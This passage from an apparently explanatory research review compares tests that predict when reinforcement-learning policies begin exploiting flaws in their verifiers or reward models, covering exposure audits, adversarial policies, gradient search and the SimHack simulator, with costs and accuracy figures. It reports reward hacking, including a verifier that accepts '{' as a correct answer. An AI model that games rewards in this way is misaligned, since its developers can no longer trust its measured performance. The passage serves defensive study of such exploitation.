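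After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, SimHack predicted the median onset for eight new training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Its average error was 11.3%, and its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the true order. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe had a larger error, 23.5%, because individual runs vary so much.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orders for the training prompts. In real runs, these delayed the onset of exploitation by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders. Exploitation tended to start earlier when easy problems came first, perhaps because this leaves the hard problems until the end, and they have few correct answers to compete with the exploits. This fits what Lyu and colleagues found about hard problems. However, SimHack needs examples of exploitation to learn from, so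 it can't reveal new flaws, only predict how exploitation of a known one will spread.

### Cost, coverage and evidence

The table compares the tests by what they require, which failures they can find, and whether anyone has linked the results to later training.

| Test | Main requirement | Failures it can find | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure audit | About 6,600 verdicts per verifier and 4,000 answers from the policy | Listed patterns that the policy already produces | Named the first exploited pattern in 18 of 18 runs, and in 3 of 4 with one pattern blocked |
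| Adversarial policy | About 192 GPU-hours per search, and a second reward model | New failures, unless the second model shares them | Retraining on them delayed exploitation |
| Search guided by the reward model's scores | Generating variants of 5% of the training pairs | New failures close to ordinary good and bad answers | No measurement of when exploitation began |
| Gradient search | The reward model's internals | Added text that raises a bad answer's score | Missed a weakness that a policy then exploited |
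| Simulated training | Ten small training runs with the flaw present | None beyond the known flaw | Predicted onset for eight recipes |

The exposure audit takes the least compute of the tests here that have direct evidence of predicting exploitation. All of Lyu and colleagues' audits together took about 12 hours on one small GPU, while an average training run took nearly five hours on a much larger one. Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours including the final training, three times as many as ordinary training. SimHack's predictions take little compute once the reference runs exist, but Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for the experiments that developed and checked the method.

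An audit can also reveal differences between verifiers that seem similar. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems, while Qwen3.8-27B, tested with the same prompt, never accepted it and accepted no string on more than 1.5% of them. This is a strong reason to prefer the second model, but only for the strings on the list. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests verifiers on automatically generated answers, similarly warns that a false-positive rate of zero in its results applies to the generated cases and not to every answer a policy might write.

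There is much less evidence on how to choose among judges in general. Lyu and colleagues mostly predicted which flaw would come first with a given verifier, and their threshold of 1.92 correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with new verifiers. The blind test of predictors on GSM8K covered only three judges. No one has compared the success rate of an adversarial search with the time until exploitation across a range of reward models, which would show whether that success rate can be used to rank them.

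A developer could also combine the two most promising tests by using an adversarial policy to find new failures, then measuring how often the policy they plan to train produces them. None of these studies includes this combination, and an ordinary policy may produce such failures so rarely that a sample of a few thousand answers contains none.
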